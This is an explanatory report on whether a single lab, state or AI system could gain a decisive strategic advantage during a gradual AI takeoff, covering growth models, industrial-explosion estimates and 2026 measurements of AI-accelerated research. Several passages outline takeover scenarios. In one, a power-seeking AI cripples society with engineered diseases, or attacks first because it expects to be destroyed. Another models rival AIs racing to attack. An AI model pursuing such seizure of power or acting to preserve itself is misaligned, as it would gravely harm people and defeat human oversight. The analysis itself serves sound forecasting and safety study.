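# Can one actor gain a decisive advantage in a slow or continuous AI takeoff?

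## What is a slow takeoff, and why is it thought to leave several powers standing?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. Researchers and bloggers have argued since at least 2008 about how abrupt that period will be. The question matters partly because a laboratory or state that leapt far ahead of everyone else overnight might be able to dictate terms to the world. Gradual progress seems to leave rivals close enough behind the leader to hold it in check, so many people treat a gradual takeoff as a safeguard against domination by one actor. Others accept that progress will be gradual but think one actor could still come to dominate.

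A takeoff starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Definitions vary a little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as performing at human level or better on most economically valuable work. Cost matters because an AI engineer that cost a thousand times a human engineer's salary would change the economy little. The takeoff ends at superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost all cognitive work.

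The usual term for the dominant position, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage if its lead in technology and other assets is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a company, a government, an alliance or an AI system pursuing its own aims. The term describes an ability, which an actor might have but decline to use. A world with one dominant actor is called unipolar, and a world in which several actors can hold each other in check is called multipolar.

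### Continuous, slow and distributed

People who call a takeoff "gradual" may mean that it is continuous (capability never jumps), slow (it takes a long time), or distributed (many firms and countries contribute to it). A takeoff can have one of these properties without the others, but much of the argument about dominance depends on treating them as the same.

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff can be continuous, with no sudden jumps in capability, and still be fast. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, where each spot is about as high as the spot a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20%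 of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in the model is continuous, but hardly anyone outside this debate would call it slow.

A continuous takeoff need not be spread across many actors, either. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the starting point for much of the later discussion, contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across "the broader economy or a large firm". If the whole acceleration can happen within one firm, we can infer little from its continuity about how many actors are involved.

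*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", because the older terms confuse the shape of progress with its date. In a smooth takeoff, AI starts helping with AI development early, which may well make the process end sooner. The older terms are still in common use.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano defined a slow takeoff by how long world output takes to double. In the wording quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise every one-year doubling would pass the test automatically, since output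 would also double over any four years that contained it.

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%, so even the "slow" phase is far outside historical experience. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a similar slow takeoff in its textbook, with growth of perhaps 10–30% a year before further acceleration. At those rates, output would double in roughly seven years at the low end and under three at the high end. Christiano called this slow because in the rival picture, growth went from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

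The definition puts no limit on how fast output can grow after the four-year doubling. Suppose world output doubles in four years, then in two years, then in one year, then in six months, then in three months. This growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. It counts as a slow takeoff even though output grows sixteenfold in the 45 months after the first doubling.

The test can also err in the other direction, by counting gradual AI development as a fast takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and have little effect on the economy until just before it overtakes everything else. To use invented numbers, suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. Total output then grows about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third,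 and in the fourth it multiplies by more than five. No four-year doubling came first, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

The definition has a more basic limitation for the question of dominance. It measures only total world output, which can double in four years whether every country grows at the same rate or nearly all the growth is in one country.

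### From gradual progress to many powers

The step from a gradual takeoff to a multipolar one usually goes by quickly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, for instance, takes it that such a takeoff "likely means more actors are involved" than if one lab suddenly jumped far ahead. Astral Codex Ten likewise expects ordinary political and economic competition to settle the outcome more than any single agent does, though with an exception for the American and Chinese governments and maybe the biggest corporations. (That is quite a large exception.)

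It took an opponent to write the reasoning out. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased an argument he had heard on several occasions, "soft" being another word for slow. It comes to roughly this:

1. Technological capability rarely jumps, so the runner-up will be only slightly less powerful than the leader.
2. No single project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.
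3. Trade and the theft or copying of technology spread each advance from whoever made it to everyone else.
4. If one actor pulls ahead anyway, the others will form a coalition to counterbalance it.

Therefore no single project or AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Christiano's essay gives the best support for the premise about the runner-up. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have one that is slightly worse. That system would already bring almost the same rate of growth and almost the same military capabilities. Some months before a project built an AI that could take over the world, a rival could spend less on a weaker system that gave a large military advantage at the time, and use it to seize the project's assets.

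Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Christiano's main opponent in this debate, rejects the premise that progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky argues that small differences in technology can make enormous differences in effect, as when a nuclear pile goes from just below to just above the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself. If Yudkowsky is right, the argument that several powers will remain rests on a false premise. The more interesting possibility for this report is that Yudkowsky is wrong and progress is smooth throughout, but it still doesn't follow that several powers will remain.

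### Where the inference breaks

Continuous progress limits how fast one actor's capability can change, but it does not by itself limit the gap between two actors. It means that each actor's capability a moment from now will be close to what it is now, which does not constrain the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. Suppose the two start level, and the leader's capability doubles every year while the follower's doubles every two years. Both improve smoothly, but after ten years the leader is 32 times as capable.

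The argument about the slightly worse system has the same flaw. Continuity guarantees that a powerful AI had a slightly weaker predecessor, but that predecessor may have been the leader's own previous model rather than a rival's.

In a continuous takeoff, a gap can't open in an instant. A leader must be somewhat ahead before it is overwhelmingly ahead, so others may notice. How much this helps them depends on whether they can respond in time. The argument's remaining premises have to show that they can, but those are claims about economics, espionage and diplomacy, and a smooth growth curve is no evidence for them. Copying that takes two years does a lot to close a gap when world output doubles every 25 years, but much less when the leader's output doubles every six months. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, guesses that runners-up might be able to resist because their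 AI would be almost as good as the leader's and would soon reach the leader's current capability. It adds in passing that the leader will be further ahead by then, and whether the runners-up are safe depends on that remaining lead.

Christiano's claim is weaker than what people infer from it. He says a project twelve months ahead of everyone else might have a decisive advantage, but that gaining such a lead would be about as hard as having airplanes thirty years before anyone else.

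The comparison measures a lead by how long the follower will need to reach the point where the leader is now. It implies that one year of the takeoff is equivalent to about thirty years of ordinary technological history, which fits the slogan Kokotajlo attributes to Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On this view, a lead that would look trivial in most industries today could be enough to dominate the world, and the only safeguard is that nobody is likely to get one. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to build and keep a lead of that size. A graph of world output can't settle this, because the answer depends on the contestants and how they compete.

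### The case that one actor could still win

A hard takeoff, meaning a fast and abrupt one, would be enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, but in 2016 Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that it isn't necessary. In military terms, the AI needs some offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences, so the question is which skills it must master and how far beyond human level.

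Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, but only moderately good at logistics and production. It cripples human society with engineered diseases and then builds its own infrastructure, starting from drone factories it bought legally. Sotala argued that if attack is generally easier than defence, a relatively small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, and the usual debates about how far an AI can improve itself before returns diminish may be irrelevant. He drew on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who holds that attackers tend to benefit from new technologies first, and that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. Schneier also thinks society has mostly won regardless, because attackers couldn't do enough damage. It is unclear whether that will stay true as technology advances.

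According to Sotala, the advantage an attacker needs depends on its circumstances and aims. An AI that relies on power plants run by people gains nothing by destroying those people unless it can run the plants itself, and indiscriminate attacks on an economy also hurt any attacker that depends on it. An actor that wants to keep the existing population alive needs subtler means, and probably more ability, than one that doesn't care. An AI that expects to be destroyed soon might attack before it is sure it could rebuild.

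This is a good argument against the idea that domination requires a sudden leap to superintelligence. It is a weaker argument that one actor would prevail over near-equals, because Sotala's AI faces humans who have no comparable system. If several actors have AI of almost the same quality and attacking takes few resources for all of them, it may be more likely that they could all wreck one another but none could dominate the rest.

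Later writers included rivals in their analysis and looked for ways the gap between them could grow. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of 30% or more that a takeoff like the one Christiano describes would put one project or AI in a position to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He relied on a model in which the leader withholds its discoveries. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. Davidson argued in 2025 that the largest economy might outgrow the rest of the world combined if growth speeds up with size. In a 2026 report for RAND, Sytsma introduced the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

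## How does a fixed lead in time become a widening gap in capability?

Christiano's comparison with airplanes measures a lead in time, by how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. We can also measure a lead by the capability ratio, which is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. The faster everyone is growing, the larger the capability ratio for a given lead in time. In most industries today, a firm six months ahead is only a little better than its competitors, so it hardly matters which measure we use. If growth speeds up enough, even a short lead in time can mean an enormous gap in capability.

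### When the doubling time is constant

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T years, and the follower moves along the same curve L years behind. The follower is now where the leader was L years ago. Since then the leader has completed L/T doublings, so the capability ratio is 2^(L/T). For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
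| 30 years | 0.017 | 1.01 |
| 4 years | 0.125 | 1.09 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |

The top row is close to today's pace of economic growth, so a six-month lead currently amounts to a gap of about 1%. The next section covers whether doubling times could ever fall to months.

The same formula gives the lead time needed for a given capability gap. To be ten times as capable as its rival, a leader needs to be about 3.3 doublings ahead. That takes a century if capability doubles every 30 years, but less than four months if it doubles every month. *AI 2027 Thoughts*, a commentary on a scenario of very rapid AI progress, says that when technological change is accelerating, we should distrust the intuition that three months is a small lead compared with the one Cortés had over the Aztecs. A three-month lead makes the leader 0.6% more capable than its rival if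 capability doubles every 30 years, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

Down the table, the doubling time falls while the lead stays at six months, but in practice the lead might not stay fixed. If growth speeds up because both actors draw on the same public technology, so that they grow at the same rate on any given date, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant and the lead in time shrinks. A leader twice as capable as its follower is four years ahead if capability doubles every four years, but only one year ahead if it doubles every year. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* discusses how a lead can lengthen when counted in ideas yet shrink in clock time because general progress has sped up.

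So faster growth all round isn't enough to widen the gap. For that, each actor's growth has to depend on its own size.

### When growth speeds up with size

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson argues that one might if growth becomes superexponential. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. But AGI and robots would let an economy turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output to reinvest. Davidson expects this to make growth superexponential, with the larger economy growing faster.

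A simple equation for growth of this kind is

dY/dt = kY²

where Y is the size of the economy and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating shows that 1/Y falls steadily, by k per unit of time. Starting from a size of Y0, this gives

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t).

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. At t = 1/(kY0), the denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy can do this, but the equation might still describe one for a while before it hits some limit.

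Now take two isolated economies with k = 1, one starting at size 2 and the other at size 1:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 0.5 |

The lead in time never changes, because growth in this model depends only on size and not on the date. At t = 0.5 the follower reaches size 2, where the leader began, and from there it repeats the leader's path exactly. It reaches 100 at t = 0.99, half a unit of time after the leader did. But the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's grows without limit. This ratio equals 1 + L/d, where L is the lead in time and d is the time left before the leader's size becomes infinite, so it rises as d shrinks towards zero and L stays fixed.

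The follower keeps growing, and by t = 0.49 its size and growth rate have both almost doubled.

A much smaller head start has a similar effect. If the economies start at 1.05 and 1, the lead in time is less than 0.05, but the leader is nearly six times as large as the follower by the time the leader reaches 100. The premise that the runner-up will be only slightly less powerful than the leader may therefore be true when the takeoff begins but badly wrong near its end.

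Both curves are continuous, and neither actor makes a sudden breakthrough. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a single hyperbolic growth law can produce a fast takeoff without switching to a new one. Whether such a curve appears to jump depends on what the observer expected. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement, and relies on judgement to extrapolate past progress. An observer who extrapolated the leader's early growth as an exponential would eventually report a huge discontinuity, and one who fitted the right hyperbola would report none, but the gap between leader and follower would be the same in both cases.

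### How strongly growth has to depend on size

The squared term was a convenient choice. A more general equation is

dY/dt = kY^(1+φ)

where the growth rate is kY^φ. The exponent φ measures how strongly growth responds to size: if an economy becomes 1% larger, its growth rate rises by about φ%. The previous example had φ = 1, and ordinary exponential growth has φ = 0.

For a leader of size A and a follower of size B, the ratio A/B grows at the rate k(A^φ − B^φ), the difference between their growth rates. If φ is above 0, the larger economy grows faster and the ratio rises. If φ is 0, the ratio is constant. If φ is below 0, the larger economy grows more slowly and the ratio falls towards 1. The lead in time is constant in all three cases.

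A positive φ guarantees that the ratio will eventually pass any level, but a small one may take a very long time about it. With starting sizes of 2 and 1 again, this is how far ahead the leader is when it reaches 100:

| φ | Ratio when the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 0.55 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.09 |

The exponent of 0.55 comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which fitted an equation of this form, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The standard error was 0.05. Growth may rise with size because a larger population and economy produce more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Roodman argues that this can outweigh the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find, because doubling capital and labour roughly doubles output even before any improvement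 in technology.

According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the world economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and has grown more slowly and steadily than it predicts since 1990. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and projected that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

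A more serious problem for the question of dominance is that Roodman's figure describes the whole world. Humanity's growth rate rose with its size, but this doesn't imply that a big country outgrows a small one. If both countries use the same ideas, their growth speeds up together, so the ratio between them stays constant and the lead in time shrinks. The case for a positive φ within one economy therefore has to come mainly from the new loop between output and artificial labour. Forethought finds that loop convincing, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

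### What the arithmetic assumes

The two economies in the example don't copy each other. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes, in describing the optimistic view, that real rivals can invest, imitate and reallocate resources. A follower that can copy the leader gets part of its growth that way, and copying may help it more as the gap widens, because there is more to copy.

The economies don't trade either. If they did, each one's growth would depend partly on the other's size, and we would compare trading blocs rather than individual economies.

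The two economies also follow the same growth law, with the same k. If k differed, a smaller economy could overtake a larger one by turning output into growth more efficiently, because the date at which each curve shoots upwards depends on kY0. Suppose the follower starts at 1 with k = 3, and the leader starts at 2 with k = 1. The follower draws level at t = 0.25, when both have reached 4, and then pulls further and further ahead.

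Finally, the gap keeps widening only if nothing stops the growth. If capability has a ceiling, a follower that nobody obstructs will reach it too, after a delay equal to the leader's lead. A leader with a six-month lead would then have to use its superiority within about six months of reaching the ceiling.

### Which capability matters for power?

Y could stand for economic output, research speed or military strength, and these needn't double at the same rate. Suppose output doubles every year and the speed of AI research doubles every three months. An actor with a six-month lead then has 1.41 times the output of its rival and 4 times the research speed, so someone who watched only the output figures would think the race was close.

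There is still a reasonable argument for watching economic output. OpenAI's *International Security* distinguishes AI's effects on military force and deterrence from its effects on the resources behind national power and on a state's ability to understand and adapt to events. A commentary on that paper, SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), cites the historian Paul Kennedy, who held that long-run economic strength has mattered more than particular weapons in deciding which states dominate. Given time, a rich country can usually buy or build whatever weapons turn out to matter.

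Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor guide to who is ahead because the contest could be over before a lead shows up in it. He argues that faster GDP growth and a decisive shift in power both result from AI capability, but they may require different capabilities and arrive after different delays. Accelerating the whole economy requires AI cheap enough to do many ordinary jobs, along with new products and the factories to make them. One very capable system might be enough to advise a government or a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. In a cold war between great powers, the most advanced AI might not be for sale, so it would barely show up in GDP.

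GDP also doesn't count improvements that nobody sells. In the discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant gave the example of a person who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only their own, so the local economy doesn't grow. Similarly, a laboratory that uses its best AI only to build better AI can gain capability that GDP doesn't measure.

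Christiano was unpersuaded by Kokotajlo's case. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that companies could deploy them widely and speed up the economy before much better systems exist. Kokotajlo had also pointed out that European powers ruled much of the world by 1700, well before world output took off. A commenter replied with population figures suggesting that growth in Britain was already unusually fast by then, and Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had first thought. The objection to using world GDP as a measure still stands, because the change showed up in the figures for Britain, the country pulling ahead.

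In the reading-group discussion, Christiano himself described how ranking actors by wealth could mislead. If AI research capacity suddenly went from a minor resource to the most important one, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources by value might hold 90% once everyone revalued them. He thought this fairly unlikely, because the change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected. In a gradual takeoff, investors and governments would have more opportunity to revalue resources in advance.

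A lead in developing AI may not translate into military strength either. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, says that a three-month gap between models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI into operation. If one army takes a year to adopt a new system and its rival takes six months, the rival can get a comparable system three months later and still field it three months earlier.

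For outright attack, the lead in time may matter more than any ratio. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts its takeoff later. The leader wins if it can prepare and carry out an attack before the follower has a defence ready, which happens when

attack time < lag + defence time.

Each AI needs the same time to get through its own takeoff, so the length of the takeoff doesn't affect whether the follower can defend itself in time. Suppose the follower is 15 days behind, the leader's attack takes 30 days and the follower's defence takes 3. The follower is ready 18 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, which is before the attack is complete, so it survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack is complete before the follower has finished its takeoff, so the follower can't defend itself in time.

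In this model, the speed of takeoff has no direct effect on how many powers remain, but it could have an indirect one. If faster progress cuts the time needed for both attack and defence to a tenth but leaves the lag at 15 days, the attack takes 3 days and the follower isn't ready until after day 15, so the leader now wins. The model also assumes that a defence completed in time will hold, however much stronger the attacker is. That is reasonable when the two sides are nearly equal, but harder to believe when the leader is 51 times as capable.

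## How short could the last doublings be?

In a takeoff, AI software and physical output would double at different speeds, because a laboratory can copy a better AI onto all its chips almost at once, while a better factory takes time to build. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect an industrial explosion, in which machines build and run more machines without human labour, to start later than the rapid growth in software and to go more slowly. A leader could be far ahead in software while its factories were barely larger than its rival's.

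### How fast could machines build more machines?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, made the most detailed estimate for physical output in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumed that machines could do all human work but that no other technology improved, and asked how quickly such an economy's equipment could produce more of itself. The calculation has four steps:

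1. Binder started from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries and give what each one buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables give each industry's equipment and buildings.
2. He replaced the workers with machines. In the central case of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees, and a data centre runs the AI that controls it.
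3. He set consumption to zero, so that the economy reinvests everything left over once it has covered its running costs and replaced worn-out equipment.
4. He used a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

An economy with a single product shows how the last step works. To use invented numbers, suppose that each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 10 cents' worth of equipment, and that making it takes 80 cents' worth of equipment in all. That leaves 40 cents a year for new equipment, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.4/0.8, or 50% a year, and doubles in about 17 months. With hundreds of products, the equation becomes

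(I − A − D)v = gBv

where the matrices A, D and B hold the inputs, replacements and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, v is the mix of industries and g is the growth rate. Only one mix contains a positive amount of everything, and its g is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

Binder estimates that output would double roughly once a year. The American economy grows far more slowly today because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

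In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds the main complications one at a time. His growth rates imply these doubling times in months, depending on how hard the factories run:

| Complications included so far | Today's hours | Round the clock, with maintenance | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
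| Construction and delivery lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume some of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption affects the doubling time most. The August article gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output, and well under two years if it reinvests everything but has to wait for construction. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. The technical series gives a doubling time of about 18 months for a solar-powered economy, excluding construction lags, but that assumes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this isn't enough.

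Binder says that growth wouldn't slow significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much. That seems to understate the effect, because in his own tables the doubling time with factories running round the clock rises from 11 months to 18. The cost of computing is also very uncertain, because plausible estimates of how much computation matches a human brain span four orders of magnitude. Binder accepts that if computing cost a thousand times more than he assumed, it could slow growth a lot until AI became more efficient.

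Davidson and Hadshar also estimated that fully automated production could double about once a year just after AGI. The doubling time may be even shorter. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumed factories could use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and, for each product, the cheapest method in any American table since 1947. This cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but he calls the adjustments a "grab bag", each with its own uncertainties. Doublings could be faster still in Davidson and Hadshar's last stage, nanotechnology, but there is no data from such an industry because none exists.

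Growth in Binder's automated economy would not by itself widen the gap between two countries. The economy's doubling time doesn't shrink as it grows, so φ, the exponent that measures how strongly growth responds to size, is zero. Binder also found similar growth rates for most of the 18 rich countries he checked. If two of them automated on the same day and reinvested the same share of output, neither would gain on the other. One would pull ahead if it started earlier or consumed less. On Binder's figures, a two-year head start means four times the production. If two countries start at the same size, one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

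### Starting from today's economy

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already consists mostly of robots and the industries that supply them. Someone would have to build all that first. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder supposes that the existing economy, of constant size Y, invests a share s of its output each year in an automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

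dK/dt = gK + sY.

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If κ is the capital needed per dollar of annual output, this takes

t = ln(1 + gκ/s)/g.

If, for illustration, g is 60% a year, κ is 2 and s is 10%, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.7 and the third 1.4. Investing 20% a year instead of 10% shortens the first doubling by only about a year.

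Binder also simulated the build-out with 71 sectors. Overall production took several years to double, and electricity generation doubled in about four years and again in another two. This closely resembles Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, where a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling. A leader's advantage in production would therefore stay modest for the first few years, and its rivals could see the construction.

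### How fast could software improve?

AI software could speed up sooner because the chips to run it already exist. A software intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, without more chips. Whether one happens depends largely on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per day. Then, in the notation of the growth equation,

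φ = 1 − 1/r.

If r is 2, φ is 0.5 and each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion fizzles out.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated for Forethought in 2025 how big such an explosion would be once AI could fully automate AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are guesses from a model with very uncertain inputs. But if progress did go three times as fast, a laboratory six months ahead would have the advantage that an eighteen-month lead gives at the normal pace.

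Years of AI progress are hard to convert into doublings because nobody has a natural unit of AI capability. One available measure is the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete, based on how long they take people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the evaluation group METR finds that this length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the current pace, an actor with a six-month lead would have AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's AI can, compared with 1.8 times at the earlier pace. But an AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as useful to an army or a factory.

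### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. That share had been below 1% in February. By August Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

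According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. It would be better if something other than Claude had done the rating. The figures also don't measure how much faster the work goes. A laboratory could automate a quarter of its tasks and barely speed up if the other three quarters limited its pace.

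METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, from a score that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

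METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

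Anthropic's own public estimate in August had been a little lower. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Using one indicator from a private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

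A faster pace doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because a new method can also cause a one-time increase in speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on a similar combined score nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts at about the same date, so the 2026 acceleration is in addition to that earlier one. The reason to suspect a feedback loop is the guess that AI caused most of the 2026 acceleration.

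METR's finding changed some forecasts a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group includes Kokotajlo, took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this speedup by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

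Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because the biggest single reason for the update was METR's estimate of the speed-up, which is very uncertain. If the true speed-up is 1.3-fold, much of the case for the new dates goes away.

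### The case for slower growth

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The questions they left open included regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation, which are still the main ones three years later.

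Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks. That is a little over four doublings, which would be more than enough to upset the balance between two countries. This reply is weaker for AI research, because a laboratory can't easily retrain unemployed drivers to judge which experiments are worth running.

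If half of research time goes into work that AI can't speed up, progress can at most double, however fast the other half becomes. This is Amdahl's law, and it already applies to some of the work at Anthropic, where The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code. If other work had taken half their time and was strictly necessary, useful code could at most have doubled. So either the other work was less of a bottleneck than that, or much of the extra code had little value.

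Experiments are another limit, since a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers would still have to share the same chips and wait for training runs to finish. Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the effect of an Anthropic model called Mythos, guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It puts the speedup needed in the model from the AI Futures Project (Lifland's group) at about eight times. Anthropic's estimate implied about forty times. METR's later finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure, unless staff productivity had risen about tenfold since the spring or most of the acceleration had some other cause.

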